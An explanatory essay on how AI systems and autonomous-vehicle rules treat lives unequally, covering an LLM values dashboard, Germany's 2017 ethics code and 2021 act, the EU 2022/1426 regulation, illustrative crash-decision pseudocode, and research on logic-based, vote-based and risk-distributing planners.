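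The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks countries by the models' answers to two questions: which country's growing influence they would welcome more, and which country they trust more to be a force for good. Neither question is about lives, so the answers don't give an exchange rate between lives in different countries. Someone can distrust a government and still think its citizens should have an equal chance of rescue.

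The dashboard also has a version of the neutral-answer problem. The models give a brief reason before choosing, so they can object, but the Center for AI Safety drops refusals before calculating the scores. If a model refused 90 of 100 comparisons between France and other countries and chose France in the remaining ten, France would appear to win every time. The Center publishes the outcome of each pair, so other researchers could count refusals as ties and see how much of each ranking remains.

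## Rules on unequal lives in codes, law and software

GPT-4o ranks countries although nobody programmed it to, so there is no way to look up why. A car's crash rules can be much more transparent, because a legislature can decide in advance which facts about the victims may count, and programmers can write out the decision line by line. Germany was the first country to pass such a law, which it based on an ethics code.

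### Rule 9 of the German ethics code

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car company executives. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules. Rule 9 has four parts:

- In unavoidable accidents, it strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".
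- It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".
- It forbids people who help to create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission answers that when a programmer writes the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. A rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest of everyone at that point, including the people it will later kill. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Taurek's islanders reason the same way, and the argument is again weaker for people who usually walk alone.

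The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court ruled against sacrificing innocent people on a hijacked plane, because this would treat them as mere instruments. But if several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thought it reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest. Its members could not fully agree on this and asked for further study.

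In the standard ruler dilemma, a car that follows rule 9 stays on course and the ruler dies. In the swapped version, the answer depends on whether the ruler on the side track was already in danger. If not, the car must not turn, and the ruler survives just as a street sweeper would. If the car is bound to hit one side or the other, rule 9 may allow it to turn toward the ruler to save the five. The citizen dilemma works the same way.

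The commission explained in Rule 8 why it didn't settle such cases. A human driver who kills one person to save several others breaks the law, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission doubted that anyone could write such a judgment into instructions in advance.

### From an ethics code to binding law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. When danger to life is unavoidable, the system may not weight lives by personal characteristics.

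The act neither includes rule 9's ban on offsetting victims nor requires cars to save the larger group. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, so a manufacturer can apparently choose whether its cars compare the number of lives at risk.

A German regulation of 2022, which the traffic-law website Verkehrslexikon reproduces, adds that a car must protect people outside it at least as much as its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

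In a 2020 report for the European Commission, an expert group instead treated a choice between two unavoidable crashes as an extreme case of the more ordinary problem of how to share the risk that remains after engineers have made cars as safe as they can. The group expected fair rules for sharing risk to settle such cases too, and didn't prescribe who should die. Its rapporteur, Santoni de Sio, presented the main results in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021).

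One of their rules is that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should be in more danger from automated cars than from comparable human drivers. Every new model has to meet this standard, so a company can't use its safest car to make up for a dangerous one. The experts also wanted developers to reduce the existing inequalities between these groups.

The binding European rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), is closer to the German act. It sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids weighting human lives by personal characteristics, and includes its own version of the Mercedes rule. The European Commission (2026) later revised several of the regulation's definitions, including the one for automated valet parking.

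| Rule | Victims' personal features | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics code (2017) | No distinctions | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| German act (2021) | No weighting | Only a general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| EU regulation (2022) | No weighting | Only a general duty to avoid collisions and minimise risk |

The ban on considering personal features matches what most people choose when a survey includes equal treatment as an option, but it conflicts with Moral Machine users' preferences for sparing executives and the young. Some laws outside Europe don't address the question. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a car to reach a state of minimal risk if its driving system fails, but has no rule for choosing between victims.

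### Whether the ban covers nationality and office

None of these clauses mentions nationality or public office. The German act doesn't list any characteristics. The government's explanation in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) mentions age, sex and constitution only as examples. It also bases the clause on human dignity and the right to life, which Germany's Basic Law grants to everyone, not only Germans. A court would therefore probably count nationality as a personal characteristic.

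It is less clear whether the ban covers public office, but it seems better to read it that way. To protect a chancellor, a car would have to identify the person and give that person's life extra weight. A government lawyer could argue that the office belongs to the state, so the car is protecting the government rather than ranking people. But if offices were exempt for that reason, a manufacturer could also favour doctors over unemployed people by calling a job a function rather than a characteristic. It would be safer for legislators to name office and nationality explicitly.

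The bill also creates a separate approval route for army, police and civil protection vehicles, some of which might one day carry or guard a head of state. The government justifies this route by saying that these vehicles have special equipment and work under special conditions. The bill doesn't present the route as permission to rank victims.

### Three designs in code

A programmer can encode the main positions in a few lines. In the pseudocode below, `stay` and `swerve` are lists of the people who would die under each option. The first design gives each person a weight. The numbers 10 and 20 are invented.

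```
function weight(person):
    w = 1
    if person is a head of state: w = w * 10
    if person has the owner's nationality: w = w * 20
    return w

function weighted_sum(stay, swerve):
    if sum of weights in swerve < sum of weights in stay:
        return "swerve"
    return "stay"
```

The second design deletes personal features and then counts.

```
function ban_then_count(stay, swerve):
    delete all personal features
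    if number in swerve < number in stay:
        return "swerve"
    return "stay"
```

The third deletes them and always stays on course.

```
function ban_then_default(stay, swerve):
    delete all personal features
    return "stay"
```

The table shows who dies under each design. The ruler and the five citizens have the same nationality as the machine's owner.

| In the vehicle's path | On the other track | Weighted sum | Ban, then count | Ban, then default |
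|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Five citizens | Five citizens | Ruler | Ruler |
| Five citizens | Ruler | Five citizens | Ruler | Five citizens |
| One citizen | Ten foreigners | Ten foreigners | Citizen | Citizen |
| Ten foreigners | One citizen | Ten foreigners | Citizen | Ten foreigners |
| One citizen | 1,000 foreigners | Citizen | Citizen | Citizen |
| 1,000 foreigners | One citizen | Citizen | Citizen | 1,000 foreigners |

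In the first row, the weighted sum is 200 for the ruler and 100 for the five citizens, so the machine swerves. The ruler's total is the product of the two factors, so this ruler also counts as 200 foreigners. A programmer who chose the factors separately might never have considered that ratio.

If the broader reading of the ban is right, German and EU law rule out the weighted sum for cars but allow the other two designs. An inspector can't identify the illegal design from its structure alone, because a weighted sum with both factors set to 1 gives the same answers as the count. The inspector also has to check the factors' values.

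Deleting personal features from the data may not be enough either. A program could infer nationality from a number plate, or office from a police escort. The third design avoids this problem because it never uses information about the victims, so its deletion step is unnecessary. But it lets 1,000 people die even when killing one person would save them.

Rule 9 doesn't quite match any of the three. A program following it would count lives only when the people on both sides are already in danger, and would otherwise stay on course. Writing the test for "already in danger" would be the difficult part.

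### Programs built from logic

Computer scientists have written programs that reason about how a death comes about. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya did so for several trolley cases in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007). Their method works roughly like this:

1. The programmer lists the available actions and writes rules for what each one leads to.
2. The program works out a scenario for each possible decision.
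3. A constraint removes every scenario that contains an intentional killing.
4. The program picks the remaining scenario with the fewest deaths.

The program first rules out any scenario that contains an intentional killing, then chooses the remaining one with the fewest deaths. When the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, neither scenario contains an intentional killing, so the program diverts the trolley and one person dies instead of five. In the footbridge case, the ban rules out pushing the man, so the five die. Because the ban concerns how people die, not who they are, the program would treat a ruler on the side track like anyone else unless somebody added a rule about rulers. A reader of the program could find that rule.

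Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that earlier programs left too much of the moral reasoning to the programmer. If the programmer labels the push an intentional killing, the program has little left to work out. Their own program represents events over time and derives which of them cause or prevent others. It can then apply the doctrine of double effect by checking whether a harm is a means of saving the five. In the footbridge case, hitting the man is a means because it stops the trolley, whereas hitting the worker on the side track does nothing to help the five.

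A similar approach could help with rule 9, since whether someone is already in danger depends on what would happen if the car did nothing. But these programs need a description of the scene with a definite number of people and known consequences, which a car's sensors don't supply.

### Rules learned from votes

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) took their rule from the public in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. This is the voting system that LaCroix criticises. They used the answers of about 1.3 million Moral Machine users to build a model of each user, which scores an outcome as

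*U* = *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ + noise

Each *x* describes a feature of the outcome, such as the number of executives involved, and each *β* measures how much a given user cares about that feature. The researchers averaged the *β* values over all users, and the resulting system picks the outcome with the highest average score instead of asking everyone to vote on each crash.

This is again a weighted sum, but voters supply the weights instead of a programmer. It also turns the users' preferences into an exchange rate between lives. If the average weights for saving someone were 1.2 for an executive and 0.8 for a homeless person, the system would treat two executives as equal to three homeless people. The status crashes couldn't show whether users would accept that trade, so much of the exchange rate would come from the researchers' assumption that people add up lives in this way.

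To use the system legally in Germany, an engineer would have to give every human character the same weight. The votes would then affect only matters such as how much the number of victims counts compared with whether they were crossing legally.

### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) started from something closer to a real car's software in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. A planner generates many possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. For each path, theirs estimates the risk to every road user as

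risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

The planner then scores each path by its total risk, how unequally the path divides that risk, and the risk to whoever is worst off. It also accounts for who is responsible for the danger and sets a limit on acceptable risk.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a car that stays on course has a 40% chance of killing the one person ahead, while swerving gives each of five other people a 10% chance of dying. Staying causes 0.4 deaths on average and swerving 0.5, so a planner that minimises total risk stays. A planner that protects the worst-off person swerves, because this lowers the highest risk anyone faces from 40% to 10%. If the person ahead were a ruler, onlookers might think the second planner had endangered five citizens out of deference, although it would have swerved for anyone.

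If each path is certain to kill someone, the highest individual risk is 100% on both, so concern for the worst-off person can't decide between them. Neither can the way the risk is divided, since on both paths one side is certain to die and the other is safe. The total risk is still lower on the path that saves the five.

Estimating harm raises a legal problem because, under the EU regulation, manufacturers should take road users' vulnerability into account but must not weight people by personal characteristics. A planner can allow for cyclists having no metal shell around them, but rule 9 forbids the car to consider the age and physical constitution that make an 80-year-old pedestrian vulnerable. A planner that used age might predict injuries more accurately and prevent more of them, but it would seem to break the rule.

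A planner that estimates harm could even put a ruler in an armoured limousine at a disadvantage. It would estimate less harm to people protected by armour, so it might hit the limousine to avoid a cyclist.

### What a car can see

Many engineers think the ruler and citizen dilemmas have little to do with driving. A car in an emergency can brake and steer by any amount, and it has only rough estimates of whom it will hit and how badly. The German commission acknowledged that no car had enough information to reliably assess a crash's effects. Its fifth rule is that cars should avoid dilemmas, for instance by driving defensively.

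A car also can't detect whether someone is a president or a foreigner, so on this view it couldn't apply a rule about heads of state. Its software sorts what the sensors detect into broad classes such as pedestrians and cyclists, and image recognition can fail at much simpler tasks than identifying a president. One system labelled an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a note with that word on it.

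This is a good reason not to expect a car to face either dilemma exactly as philosophers state it, but it doesn't show that cars treat everyone equally. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, reply that small differences in risk add up across many vehicles. Bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, protect the car but make a collision more dangerous for any pedestrian it hits. Fitting one makes some deaths more likely, even though nobody who does so is choosing a victim.

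A car's position in its lane can do the same. Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to keep a little further from lorries and therefore pass closer to cyclists. If this adds a one in 100 million chance of killing a cyclist on each pass, and the cars pass cyclists 5 billion times a year, about 50 more cyclists will die each year. The engineer who chose the distance has traded cyclists' safety for that of the cars' occupants, whether the change saves 500 occupants, 50 or none.

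Nationality could matter in the same indirect way. A system trained mostly on one country's streets may be worse at predicting how foreign visitors will behave, for example if they look the wrong way before crossing. The visitors would then be at greater risk even though the software contained no information about nationality. A ban on weighting people by personal characteristics probably does not cover this, because nobody has assigned a weight.

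Regulators could look for such differences by comparing how often cars nearly hit visitors and locals in similar situations. Near-collisions are more useful than deaths, which are so rare that the European experts thought conclusive statistics might take decades. The argument from small risks works less well for rulers, because a country has only one head of state at a time and cars would encounter that person too rarely for a pattern to emerge.

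Other machines may have records of exactly who is in danger. A coastguard's dispatch software could have passenger lists for two sinking ships that include nationalities and official titles. It could compute the weighted sum without better sensors, and the German and EU clauses wouldn't prevent this because they apply only to motor vehicles.
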